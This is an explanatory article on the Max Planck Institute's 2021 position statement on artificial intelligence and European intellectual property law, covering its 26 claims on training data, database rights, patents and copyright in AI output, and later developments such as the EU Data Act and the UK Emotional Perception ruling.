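# The Max Planck Institute's 2021 position statement on artificial intelligence and intellectual property law

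## How the statement came about, 2016 to 2021

On 9 April 2021 the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, a legal and economic research institute in Munich, published a position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) and intellectual property, the branch of law that gives people and firms rights over creative works, inventions and some kinds of information. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law* (Drexl, Hilty and colleagues, 2021) assesses in 26 pages how well existing European law fits AI, from the data developers use to train systems to the texts, images and inventions the systems produce. Josef Drexl and Reto Hilty were directors of the Institute, and their ten co-authors were three senior research fellows and seven junior fellows working on doctorates.

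The statement covers only substantive European law, meaning the rules that define the rights themselves, in the fields of copyright, patents, designs, databases and trade secrets. It deals mainly with the law as it stood, though a few of its claims are outright proposals for reform.

The core of the statement is a list of 26 numbered claims, which the authors sorted by how confident they were. Sixteen come under the words "It can be stated that", six come under "It is likely that", and four concern questions that still need research. Claim 22, which rejects a new right in AI-generated output, is in the most confident group, but the authors limited even that claim to the "current state of knowledge".

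### The rights involved

Most of these rights are exclusive, meaning the holder can forbid others to use what the right covers. They differ a good deal in what they cover and how long they last. EU law sets the durations below, except for patents, where the European Patent Convention does.

| Right | What it covers | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | The original expression in a text, picture, piece of music or computer program, but not the ideas behind it | The author, or whoever acquires the rights from the author | The author's life plus 70 years |
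| Related rights | A performance or an investment, such as a sound recording, a film or a broadcast | Performers, record and film producers, broadcasters, press publishers | From 2 years (press publications) to 70 years (published sound recordings) |
| Patent | A new technical invention that is not obvious to a person skilled in the field | The inventor, or the inventor's employer or other successor | Up to 20 years from filing |
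| Registered design | The new appearance of a product | The designer or the designer's employer | Up to 25 years |
| Database right | A substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database | The maker who invests | 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term |
| Trade secret | Information that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret | Whoever lawfully controls the information | As long as it stays secret |

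Copyright depends on a creative person. The EU's Court of Justice requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, as shown by free and creative choices. Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke concluded in *Authorless AI-assisted productions* that the author must be human, based on that case law and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Related rights don't require a creative author. A record producer, for example, gets one for making a recording, even if it isn't creative. People who want legal protection for AI output therefore often propose a new related right.

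Trade secret law gives weaker control than the others. It protects only against unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure, so a competitor who discovers the same information independently may use it. The database right exists alongside copyright and rewards spending on collecting existing data, but not on creating new data.

### How training turns data into a model

Most of the statement concerns machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical function, called a model, to examples. Training the model means finding the numbers in that function.

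A very small model might estimate the price of a flat from its floor area: price = *w* × area. The number *w* is a weight. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say *w* = 1, in thousands of euros per square metre. Suppose the first example is a flat of 50 square metres that sold for 200,000 euros. The model's estimate is 50,000, which is 150,000 too low. A loss function turns that error into a single figure, often its square, and the training algorithm then shifts *w* in the direction that makes the figure smaller. With the squared error the rule is

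new *w* = *w* − *r* × 2 × area × (estimate − price),

where *r*, the learning rate, is a small number that the programmer picks. If *r* is 0.00002, *w* moves from 1 to 1.3 and the estimate rises to 65,000. After many examples *w* settles near the value that fits all the flats best.

An artificial neural network uses the same procedure on a much larger function, built from layers of small functions ("neurons") with a weight on each connection. Training produces the weights, a long list of numbers, and the finished model can run without the training data. But somebody had to obtain and copy that data first, so the law can apply to an AI system at three points: the input data, the function with its weights, and the output.

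Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke listed the many decisions people make in this process. Practitioners choose and clean the data, label it where the method needs labels, design the structure of the model, set the learning rate and the loss function, and then select among models and outputs. Several people may share this work, and the eventual user may not be one of them. Still, they judged that no system of the time produced anything without human intervention. That claim was the main point at issue between the Institute and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in 2020.

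### From rights in data to AI

The Institute's work on AI grew out of an earlier debate about data. In the mid-2010s European policymakers were debating whether firms should own the data that their machines and services produce. The Institute published position statements on 16 August 2016 and 26 April 2017, the second in reply to a European Commission consultation, and in both it opposed new rights in data as unjustified and unnecessary. Drexl, Hilty and colleagues (2020) later summed up the reasoning in *Comments of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*: exclusive rights would most likely discourage firms from sharing data with competitors, suppliers and customers, would make it harder for newcomers to enter markets, and might eventually hold back AI itself. Unlike land or machines, data can be used by many people at once without being used up, so a right to exclude can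 deny others a benefit even where the owner would lose nothing by sharing.

The Institute was more open to rights of access, at least for particular sectors. It also thought that anyone proposing a new right should first show that a less intrusive measure would not work. It applied the same test to AI output in 2021.

In January 2017 a European Parliament report on civil law rules for robotics called for criteria for when a work produced by a computer or robot counts as an intellectual creation in the copyright sense. The Institute's researchers decided to learn the technology before addressing such questions. They held a workshop on its technical aspects on 11 June 2019 and published a paper, *Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, the same year. The statement's account of the technology is based on that workshop and on further reading.

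Some of what they learned is directly relevant to the law. Evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidate solutions and keep the best, need no training data, so treating AI and training data as inseparable in the debate leaves out part of the field. Outsiders also find it hard to reconstruct a machine learning system from its behaviour, which gives firms a stronger reason to rely on secrecy.

### The WIPO consultation

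WIPO, a United Nations agency, held a meeting in May 2018 on how intellectual property offices use AI to handle applications. In September 2019 it turned to policy and held the first session of a series called the WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence. On 13 December its secretariat issued the *Draft Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which set out questions about patents, copyright, data and designs. The secretariat asked the public whether these were the right questions, but did not yet ask for answers to them.

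The Institute replied directly to WIPO on 11 February 2020, three days before the deadline and fourteen months before the statement. Its nine-page submission had the same twelve authors as the statement. WIPO published a revised paper on 29 May 2020, after receiving more than 250 submissions from governments, companies, universities and individuals.

The Institute's most basic objection was to WIPO's statement in the draft that "it would now seem clear that inventions can be autonomously generated by AI". Drexl and colleagues replied that this premise needed explanation and support, and pointed out that a WIPO background document of May 2019 had treated autonomous problem-solving by AI as science fiction. WIPO's revised version, *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), keeps the beginning of the sentence but ends it with the much safer observation that "the role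 of AI in the invention process is increasing". WIPO also revised its statement on copyright that AI produces literary and artistic works autonomously, writing instead that AI is "increasingly capable of generating" them.

WIPO dropped its assertion that AI already invents autonomously, but it kept its questions about how the law should treat AI-generated inventions and added more. It also still wrote that AI may increasingly generate designs autonomously.

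The Institute had also complained about undefined terms, and had proposed three categories of invention: AI-generated, AI-assisted (a person uses AI as a tool to invent) and AI-implemented (AI is part of the invention itself). WIPO added a glossary with the first two, defining AI-generated output as output "without human intervention" and AI-assisted output as output with "material human intervention and/or direction". These definitions leave a gap for output that has human involvement but no author, such as a machine translation where a person chooses the text and starts the program but makes no creative choice about the result. Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke preferred to call such output "authorless AI-assisted productions", a term from an earlier report on trends in AI. In their view, the works that people call AI-generated are in fact AI-assisted, and many contain enough original human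 input for copyright. WIPO did ask in the glossary how much human input should count as material, which is close to the question the Institute had called more urgent than full autonomy.

WIPO left out the third category, and its revision is somewhat muddled here. The Institute had explained that the long legal disputes concerned computer-implemented inventions, such as a brake controlled by software, and not computer-assisted ones, such as a brake designed on a computer. WIPO replaced "computer-assisted" with "computer-implemented", but then described AI-assisted inventions as similar to *other* computer-implemented inventions. This wording treats AI-assisted inventions as computer-implemented, although the Institute wanted to keep the two separate.

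WIPO also added sections on trade secrets and trademarks, two subjects the Institute had identified as missing. These matches alone are weak evidence that the Institute influenced WIPO. IPWatchdog (2020), a news site on patents and related law, reported in February that several submissions had pointed out the absence of both subjects. Its later article comparing the two versions, *WIPO Revises and Expands AI Policy Issues* (2020), mentions criticism from several sides about missing definitions. WIPO received more than 250 submissions and would probably have made these changes without the Institute's.

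The wording is better evidence. The Institute had suggested that WIPO first ask whether "the current rules on disclosure" still serve their purpose ("the underlying policy rationale") when the invention itself contains AI. Disclosure is a patent applicant's duty to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. WIPO's new opening question on disclosure uses both quoted phrases, but applies them to AI-generated and AI-assisted inventions. The Institute had doubted that disclosure was a problem for AI-assisted inventions, since a patent describes the solution and need not describe the tools used to find it.

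The trademark section contains an even closer match, a question that shares 28 consecutive words with a sentence in the Institute's comments. The Institute had written that trademark concepts rest on human perception and might need rethinking as marketers turn to AI and more consumers use it through internet-connected devices. WIPO updated the revised paper in 2026, but states that the text primarily reflects the position in 2020. In June 2020, IPWatchdog quoted the disclosure question in its present form and counted six trademark questions, as there are now. The 28 words very likely came, directly or indirectly, from the Institute's comments. The match is good evidence that the secretariat used the comments for particular questions, but much weaker evidence that the Institute changed its mind about autonomous invention.

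Elsewhere WIPO reordered its questions much as the Institute had asked. In the draft, WIPO asked who should own the copyright in deep fakes, meaning simulated likenesses of real people. The Institute answered that the first question was whether deep fakes should have copyright at all, and WIPO put that question first in the revision. WIPO also added a question about what evidence would justify a separate system of rights for AI-generated inventions. Other requests had no effect. WIPO kept the term "AI-generated works", which the Institute disliked because "works" already suggests copyright protection, and it continued to raise legal personality for AI only under copyright. The secretariat said it had filled clear gaps and made no change where submissions disagreed.

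### Parliament and Commission, autumn 2020

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies*, by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. Like WIPO and the Institute, Parliament distinguished AI-assisted human creations from AI-generated ones. It rejected legal personality for AI, arguing that this could discourage human creators. It said that any rights should go only to natural or legal persons who had created the work lawfully, and only if the owners of copyright in the material used had given permission.

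The resolution was ambivalent about whether AI-generated works should be protected. Parliament held that the law must protect technical creations generated by AI to encourage investment. But it also considered that works machines produce autonomously might not qualify for copyright, because originality is linked to a natural person. It left open the possibility of common EU rules if such works did qualify. Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke noted that the Parliament's report also raised the idea of assessing whether to give copyright to the person who lawfully prepares and publishes such a work, provided that the designers of the technology do not object. They thought granting copyright on this basis was incompatible with the EU's concept of a work. They seem right under the case law at the time, since preparing and publishing something involves no creative choice about its content.

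The Commission was more cautious. In its intellectual property action plan of 25 November 2020, it regarded autonomous creation by AI as mostly a matter for the future, said that AI systems should not count as authors, and found the existing framework broadly suitable for AI-assisted creations.

The Institute addressed its statement to this debate. Drexl and colleagues cited WIPO's revised paper and the Parliament's draft report of April 2020, although the Parliament had adopted its final resolution nearly six months earlier. They repeated a complaint from their comments to WIPO that the discussion dealt mostly with output. Their own list focuses less on output, with thirteen claims on data, seven on algorithms, models and weights, and six on output. The statement also omits trademarks, although they had criticised WIPO's draft for the same omission.

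## What the statement said about training data and models

A developer who collects training data may need permission under copyright, the database right or trade secret law, and sometimes under all three. The Institute gave priority to training data because it saw a lasting mismatch between supply and demand, as it explained in *Interactions between Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law*, its account of the project. On models, it thought the basic techniques should stay free for everyone and that developers could already protect their investment well enough.

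### The database right

Drexl and colleagues argued in claim 1 that copyright in a training dataset is rare, because developers select and arrange the data for technical rather than creative reasons. The database right is a more serious obstacle, since it requires only a substantial investment. But spending on creating the data doesn't count, as the Court of Justice ruled in 2004 in cases about horse races and football fixtures. A football league has to draw up its fixture list anyway, so it needs no extra reward for it.

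If a company pays a hospital for 100,000 existing X-ray images, the price can count as an investment in obtaining them. It is less clear whether the company can also count the fees it then pays radiologists to label the tumours. The fees count if labelling is a way of verifying and presenting images the company already had, but not if each label is a new piece of data. The statement sets out both readings in claim 2 without choosing between them. Labelling usually costs a lot, so this choice may decide whether the dataset has any protection.

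The authors applied the same rules to models in claim 18. A database must consist of independent elements that are individually accessible and informative on their own. Simple linear models fail this test, but the authors thought complex neural networks might pass because each neuron's function can be accessed separately. That seems doubtful, since a single neuron's function is usually about as uninformative on its own as a single weight. The authors rejected protection for weights because a weight means nothing once detached from its model.

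The authors' other, stronger argument is that training creates new data, so what a developer spends on labelling, computing power and expertise to make a model is an investment in creation. This rules out the database right for a new model, whatever its structure. Later investment in an existing model might still qualify. The authors also warned that German courts had started to blur the distinction between creating data and collecting it.

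In claim 23 they discussed databases that AI systems fill with their own inferences, and complained mainly about how long the database right lasts. A maker who finishes a database in 2021 holds the right until the end of 2036, because the 15-year term starts on the following 1 January. If the maker substantially updates it in 2030, the updated database gets its own term, to the end of 2045. A machine learning system may update its database all the time, so the right could last for as long as the system runs. They cited a 2002 Munich court decision to show how little change might be enough for a new term.

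One remedy they considered was registration, where the maker would have to prove that a change was substantial. This would reduce the uncertainty and discourage trivial claims. But they thought registration had other shortcomings, which they didn't name, and preferred to abolish the right.

Part of the case for abolition is weak. The statement argued that makers need less protection because models cost little to reproduce once they are on the market. In the usual economics of intellectual property, low copying costs are the reason for protection, because competitors can cheaply copy what was expensive to make. The statement's points about fast innovation and about databases that are the only source of their data are stronger, but they support a shorter or narrower right more clearly than abolition.

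### The Data Act's partial answer

The EU has since narrowed the database right but kept it. The Commission reviewed the right while preparing the Data Act, a regulation on access to data from connected devices. The European Commission's *Study to support an impact assessment* (2022), which outside researchers wrote, compared four main options in detail:

- exclude machine-generated data from the right;
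- exclude it, and for other databases make infringement depend on economic harm;
- exclude it, but give makers a lighter protection against unfair uses;
- include it expressly.

None of these options would have abolished the right. The researchers preferred the first, because firms mostly need no extra incentive to produce sensor data and already protect it by other means, so the right would give them little except a chance to bring opportunistic lawsuits. A lighter protection would have left mixed databases under two overlapping regimes. The Court of Justice had already moved towards considering economic harm in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons*, two months after the statement, when it asked whether a use threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment.

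The researchers acknowledged that the evidence for all this was thin. They relied mainly on a survey, interviews and earlier academic work. They also found that the right did not yet seem to be a serious obstacle to sharing machine-generated data, although they thought AI might change that. This finding is somewhat at odds with the Institute's earlier claim that the right "already creates monopolistic effects", particularly in databases that are the only source of their data.

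Article 43 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, follows the approach the researchers preferred. As EU Law Analysis (2024) explained, it removes the database right for data from connected products and related services, without expressly amending the Database Directive. A tractor maker, for example, can't use the right to stop a farmer from sharing the tractor's sensor readings. But recital 112 of the Act, which DATUREX reprints, leaves the right in place for data outside the Act's scope, so collections of text and images from the web can still qualify for it.

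The sui generis database right may also still cover data that software infers from sensor readings. Nexus Security's *Looking at Article 43 of the EU Data Act* gives the example of researchers who want statistics derived from health monitors and might still need a licence. The Institute based its argument for abolishing the right on inferred data, in Claim 23, so Article 43 may well not address that case.

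In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Data Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council still disagreed substantially on it at the start of July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), so the package had not changed Article 43 by then.

### Mining, trade secrets and injunctions

Copyright matters for training because developers normally have to copy works to analyse them. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two text and data mining exceptions that allow this. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, copy works they can lawfully access and mine them for scientific research, and contracts can't override it. Article 4 applies to anyone and covers commercial purposes, but right holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and the directive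 doesn't stop contracts from overriding this exception.

In claim 3, Drexl and colleagues judged that there was too much uncertainty about the conditions and scope of these exceptions. They didn't list the uncertainties, but some are apparent from the directive. It doesn't mention training AI models, and it doesn't fully specify what form an opt-out must take. National legislators had until June 2021 to write the exceptions into law, so courts had hardly begun to apply them when the statement was published.

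The statement considered three other ways to get more flexibility and found none that worked. The older list of copyright exceptions, in a 2001 directive, is closed and raises similar doubts when applied to AI. Some scholars had proposed relying directly on fundamental rights, but in three 2019 judgments the Court of Justice refused to let those rights justify exceptions beyond the ones in the directives. The third option was fair use, the American defence that lets courts weigh each use on its merits, but the statement considered it politically impossible to introduce in Europe.

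Even where copyright law permits mining, trade secret law may not (claim 4). Suppose a drug company lets a university laboratory read its confidential test reports, under a contract that limits use of the information to checking the safety of one drug. The laboratory wants to run all the reports through a program that looks for side effects shared by several drugs. Article 3 allows the copying, because the laboratory has lawful access. But the information in the reports is a trade secret, so the laboratory could still be liable under the Trade Secrets Directive, which makes it unlawful to use a secret in breach of a contractual limit.

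The laboratory could argue that it had no valid duty to breach, because contract terms that contradict Article 3 are unenforceable. The statement did not discuss this argument, which would work better against a clause that bans mining than against one that limits the use of the information by any method. Neither directive settles the conflict, and the statement claimed only that trade secrets "can hinder" mining, which seems right.

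Claim 7 covers remedies for infringement. In Europe, a right holder who proves infringement normally gets an injunction, a court order to stop. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *eBay v MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, that injunctions should not be automatic. The right holder must show irreparable harm that money can't compensate for, and the court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. If the right holder fails this test, the infringer may continue in return for payment. Drexl and colleagues wanted a similar limit in European law where protected data are indispensable to later innovation.

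Suppose a developer spends 10 million euros training a model on data from 200 suppliers, and one of them, whose licence would have cost 20,000 euros, later claims a database right. If a court can stop the whole product, that supplier can demand far more than 20,000 euros, because the developer may otherwise have to retrain the model. If the court can only award money, the demand should stay much closer to the licence fee. Uncertainty about the database right makes the problem worse, since the developer often can't tell beforehand which suppliers have a valid claim.

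The proposal's drawback is that judges have to set a price that the parties would otherwise negotiate. The statement gave no method for setting it. Claim 5, which recommends pooling data to make licensing cheaper, did reject payment limited to the cost of copying, on the grounds that data holders need a reason to invest in quality. The idea has some basis in European as well as American law. Under the EU's 2004 enforcement directive, member states may already let courts order payment instead of an injunction if the infringer was not at fault and an injunction would do disproportionate harm.

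The statement raised a related concern about stolen data (claim 10). The Trade Secrets Directive restricts the sale of "infringing goods", meaning goods that significantly benefit from an unlawfully acquired secret. If an engineer steals a competitor's records of machine failures and uses them to train a model that predicts breakdowns, the model probably meets that definition. The statement described this outcome as bad for welfare, because it blocks a useful product even where selling the model would not reveal the records. It cited Japan, where 2019 government guidelines rule out this outcome for new models trained on misappropriated data.

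The statement classes this claim as "likely", and the caution is warranted. Taking the data would remain unlawful, but the law deters a thief less if they may keep selling the model. The statement doesn't account for this. Its argument also assumes that the model doesn't reveal the data, but some models do, as in the later Munich case about song lyrics that a model had memorised.

The other claims on data are less developed. The statement criticises the lack of compulsory licences for uses in the public interest (claim 6). The Data Act has only partly filled this gap because, outside emergencies, a public body must first exhaust other ways of getting the data, as Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* explains. The statement also says that training can violate an author's right to object to derogatory treatment of a work (claim 8). It calls for consistency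 between intellectual property and rules on access to data (claim 9), and proposes research on widely shared secrets, limits on combining datasets, and open licences (claims 11 to 13).

### Patents and secrecy for models

The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs from patents, but only "as such". A model is a mathematical function, so nobody can patent one in the abstract, but an inventor can patent a specific technical use, such as a heart monitor in which a neural network detects irregular heartbeats. In claim 14, Drexl and colleagues asked patent offices to apply this rule properly by requiring patent claims to name the technical use and cover nothing beyond it. Other people could then use the same kind of network for translation or weather forecasts.

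Critics called neural networks black boxes because people often can't explain how they reach their results, and doubted that patent applicants could meet the disclosure requirement for them. In claim 15 the authors replied that reproducing a network doesn't require explaining it. An applicant can specify the training algorithm and the criteria for selecting the data. If training starts from random weights, the applicant can also disclose the random number generator and its seed, the number that determines the generator's output. The authors contrasted this with some biological inventions, which may depend on factors nobody can control.

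Exact reproduction may not be necessary. Two training runs of the heart monitor's network would produce somewhat different weights, but if both resulting networks detect irregular heartbeats about equally well, a skilled person can carry out the invention. The reasons behind a pattern may not matter either. For instance, a patent on a method of finding anomalies in data need not explain why the anomalies occur.

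This argument shows that applicants can disclose enough, but the authors didn't claim that they always do. In T 161/18 (2020), a European Patent Office appeal board found the description of a neural network for measuring heart output insufficient because it didn't disclose suitable training data. *Shedding light on the black box* (Kampmann and Maidl, 2026) discusses six appeal decisions that mark the minimum an applicant must disclose, and reports that some applicants fall far short of it. That fits claim 15, since better drafting can fix a missing description but not an invention that nobody can reproduce.

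The statement also said that AI patents still add useful knowledge despite the many academic papers on AI, because patents describe practical applications (claim 19). It left open whether a compulsory licence is needed for AI techniques used as research tools (claim 20).

The statement said in claim 16 that developers of algorithms, models and weights have enough protection without new rights. The economic case for intellectual property is that people underinvest in things others can freely copy. If developers can already prevent copying through secrecy, contracts, technical locks and unfair competition law, another exclusive right adds costs without correcting a market failure. The statement added that firms should not use these tools to recreate rights that legislators have deliberately refused.

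The statement said that these means "appear to be generally working", but offered no data. This is also in some tension with claims 4 and 10, which describe trade secrets as an obstacle to innovation. One could answer that trade secret law, unlike a patent, leaves competitors free to develop the same model independently. But secrecy no longer protects a model's weights once the developer publishes them, and licence terms bind only those who accept them.

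### Whether a model is a computer program

Under the EU's Software Directive, copyright protects computer programs. In the heading of claim 17, Drexl and colleagues denied that models or algorithms count as computer programs, but their reasoning below it is less firm. They defined a program as instructions in a programming language that a computer can execute, and noted that copyright does not protect a program's ideas and functions. This rules out protection for abstract algorithms. But they accepted that models "could be protected as a computer program" to the extent that someone can express them in code, though they questioned whether such a model would be original and who its author would be.

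In the flat-price model described earlier, a programmer can write "price = *w* × area" as code that runs. That is a program, though too trivial for copyright, and a longer one could be original. But the value of *w* came from training, and no person chose it creatively. Nearly all the numbers in a large network come about this way. The reasoning therefore supports a narrower claim than the heading, namely that a trained model may be a program but its weights will rarely have an author. The statement does list claim 17 among those it presents as only likely.

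The UK Supreme Court later gave a different answer to a similar question in patent law. Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a system that uses a neural network to recommend music, videos or texts likely to cause a similar emotional response. The UK patent office refused the application in 2022 because it considered the invention a computer program as such. The High Court disagreed in 2023, but the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in 2024. According to NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026), the Court of Appeal treated the weights and biases (constants that the network adds to its weighted sums) as the program.

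The UK Supreme Court held in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) that a neural network is a program for a computer, because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data to produce a desired result. The judges saw no reason to limit programs to the sequences of commands that conventional computers execute. According to IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), they regarded the whole network as the program, even if a manufacturer has fixed its weights permanently in hardware. They also saw no legal difference between instructions a human writes and instructions a computer generates.

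This ruling counts against the technical half of claim 17, since the court rejected a definition of "program" much like the one the Institute used. It has little bearing on the copyright half, because the judges were interpreting the European Patent Convention, to which the UK still belongs, and not the Software Directive. Being a program can also exclude an invention from patents, whereas software copyright requires it. Copyright also depends heavily on whether a human or a machine produced the instructions, because only a human can be an author.

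The ruling is also relevant to claim 14. The judges classed the network as a program but held that the invention was not a program "as such", because it used hardware. The European Patent Office already took this view, under which any hardware, however ordinary, is enough. The exclusion therefore does little to keep basic techniques free. Keeping them free depends instead on later steps, in which examiners disregard features that contribute nothing to the invention's technical character and ask whether the rest is obvious.

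The Supreme Court sent the application back for those steps, and the patent office refused it again on 1 October 2026, this time for lack of inventive step, according to Digital Policy Alert. World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'* reports that the company's counsel accused the office of "archaic thinking" and that the hearing officer insisted he had followed the Supreme Court.

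## What the statement said about AI output, and the case for new rights

Claims 21 to 26 concern what AI systems produce. In claim 21, Drexl and colleagues wrote that copyright clearly does not cover output that an AI system generates autonomously. Whether it covers output that a person makes with AI depends heavily on the case. They called the amount of human guidance required the crucial issue, but did not say how much is enough.

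Authorities have since differed on when copyright protects AI-generated material. The US Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its AI-generated images. Mills (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, also reports that the US Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to review a ruling that AI systems cannot hold copyright. A Chinese court, by contrast, protected an image because the user had determined some of its details through prompts, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* of March 2026. Someone who only writes prompts may therefore hold copyright in China but probably not in the United States.

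The law already protects some AI output even when no human creativity went into it. A company that records a song composed by an AI system can hold a record producer's right in the recording. Drexl and colleagues doubted that this was good for society. Claim 22 is about whether legislators should add a new right for output that existing law does not protect.

### The argument against a new right

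Claim 22 starts from the two traditional reasons for intellectual property rights, which are that creators deserve them for their personality and effort, and that the market would produce too little without them. The first reason can't apply where no human creator was sufficiently involved. The second might, but Drexl and colleagues say that those who want a new right must show that the market is failing. In their view, nobody had done so by April 2021.

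A year earlier, three of the statement's authors had examined both reasons in more detail in *Intellectual Property Justification for Artificial Intelligence* (Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer, 2020), applying them separately to AI tools and to AI output. In a summary of the essay for an Oxford law blog, Hilty and colleagues split the first reason into three theories: people own the fruits of their labour, a creation expresses its maker's personality, and a right is a fair reward for enriching society. All three assume a human being. They thought that using the programmer's effort to justify rights in whatever the program later generates stretched the theories too far, since the human link weakens with each step. The designer of an image generator, for example, makes no choice about a picture that a stranger requests three years later.

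The economic case for a right is weaker when the output costs less to make. Suppose a publisher pays a writer and an illustrator 20,000 euros for a children's book and earns 5 euros on each copy, so it has to sell 4,000 copies to recover the money. A rival who copies the book doesn't have that cost and can charge less, so without copyright the publisher may never commission it. If an AI system produces a similar book for 200 euros, the publisher needs to sell only 40 copies, and may well do so before anyone copies it.

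Hilty and colleagues found no market failure for AI tools, which firms can protect through secrecy, but they were less sure about output. Secrecy can't protect a published picture, and they wrote that a right in AI-generated output "may be justified". They asked whether firms had really invested in the output, and whether firms would invest less if they couldn't recover the money. They noted that AI may have drastically cut the cost of producing output, but that some AI-driven processes still need a lot of money and labour.

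On output, the 2020 essay is more open than claim 22. The two are compatible only because claim 22 says that nobody had proved the case yet, so it matters a lot who has to prove it. Hilty and colleagues started from the EU treaties' commitment to a market economy, in which an exclusive right is an intervention that needs a justification. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Cuntz, Fink and Stamm 2024), an economic paper published by WIPO, similarly recommends asking whether a market failure still exists before changing the law. There is also a practical reason to wait, because legislators find it hard to take rights back. The EU, for instance, has narrowed the database right but has not abolished it. These are good reasons to wait for evidence, but they don't show that the market works without a right in AI output.

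### The case for protection

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, has probably made the best-known case for protecting AI output. He leads the Artificial Inventor Project, whose patent attorneys have filed applications around the world that name an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?* (Kim, Drexl and colleagues, 2021) quotes the project's aim as showing the "need for appropriate policies to address IP challenges". Abbott accepts that a patent can't motivate a machine, but argues that it can motivate the people who build, own and use one.

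Others make the same argument about copyright. Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman have defended copyright in AI-generated works on utilitarian grounds. Shtefan (2025), in *Sui generis protection of AI-generated outputs in Ukraine*, counts the legal scholar Tim Dornis among those who want protection to encourage investment in AI.

Jonathan Beach, the Australian judge who ruled in favour of DABUS in July 2021, wrote that "computer inventorship would incentivise the development by computer scientists of creative machines". Xiang's commentary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?*, quotes Beach's warning that a narrower reading of "inventor" would "inhibit innovation not just in the field of computer science" but in every science that might use such machines.

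Kim and three colleagues at the Institute answered Abbott that September. They called the incentive argument speculative, because nobody had shown a market failure and AI patenting had surged without any such rule. They also doubted that machines respond to incentives as people do, but Abbott's argument is about incentives for people. The surge is weak evidence, since those applicants could name human inventors and get their patents in the ordinary way. Their better point was that naming the machine as the inventor takes credit away from the people who set up the computation, which might discourage them.

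Goold (2025) disagreed with Abbott and Rothman in *The dubious utilitarian argument for granting copyright in AI-generated works*, arguing that incentives are only half of the calculation. He concluded that society would probably be better off leaving AI-generated works in the public domain.

Abbott has also argued that the lack of protection encourages concealment. If only human inventions can get patents, people have a reason to pass off an AI system's invention as their own, which devalues the work of real inventors. Or a firm may keep the invention secret, so that the public never gets the description a patent would contain. Secrecy works mainly for things like manufacturing processes, because competitors can take apart a product that is on sale.

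On secrecy, Hilty and colleagues had replied that firms' open innovation strategies and the culture of sharing in AI already serve the purpose of disclosure. That reply is less convincing now that the leading developers publish little about how they train their best models. On concealment, the Institute's answer follows from claim 24. If the person using the AI is the inventor, that person has nothing to hide. This answer holds only if claim 24 is right about how AI is involved in inventing.

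The economic case for a new right seems strongest where discovery is cheap but development is expensive. An AI system might propose a drug molecule in a day, but the clinical trials could still cost hundreds of millions of euros, and a rival could then copy the approved drug. The market failure therefore remains even when the molecule costs little to find. But EU law already prevents rivals from relying on the original maker's trial data for some years, and supporters of a new right would have to show that this protection is not enough.

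### Ukraine and the United Kingdom

Two countries' laws give some idea of how such a right works in practice. Ukraine's law took effect on 1 January 2023. Shtefan explains that it covers objects that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation and that differ from existing similar objects. Copyright covers works that people create using computers as tools. According to AIPPI's *Sui Generis*, an article from an international association of intellectual property specialists, the holder may be the person who started the process, the developer, a licensee or someone else with rights in the software. Protection lasts 25 years.

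Shtefan would rather create a separate right than extend copyright, but she criticises this one as too strong. It arises automatically, has no exceptions, and gives the holder a full set of exclusive rights. The criteria are also unclear. If someone generates 10,000 pictures of sunsets in an afternoon, each picture that differs from existing ones could qualify for 25 years of protection.

There is little evidence of the right's effects. Shtefan reported no cases in which it had been applied, and Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, found no landmark Ukrainian copyright decisions on AI. The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024) reports that the office registered works containing material that the right protects, but it did not register the right itself.

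Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) adds that Ukrainian authors have begun to disclose AI-generated content in their works. That fits the argument that people are more honest about AI when the law protects its output. But the US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content even though it doesn't protect that content, and it has registered hundreds of works that include some. A disclosure rule may therefore encourage much the same honesty without a new right.

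The UK rule, which dates from 1988, gives 50 years of copyright to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as the author. With a general-purpose AI system, this will usually be the person who wrote the prompt. Lord Young, the minister responsible, wanted to "allow investment in artificial intelligence systems, in the future, to be made with confidence".

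The UK government acknowledges a flaw in the rule. The rule applies only to original works, and originality now depends on creative choices, which a work without a human author can't show. The government thought a court would still find some meaning for the rule, but there is no case law on what that meaning would be.

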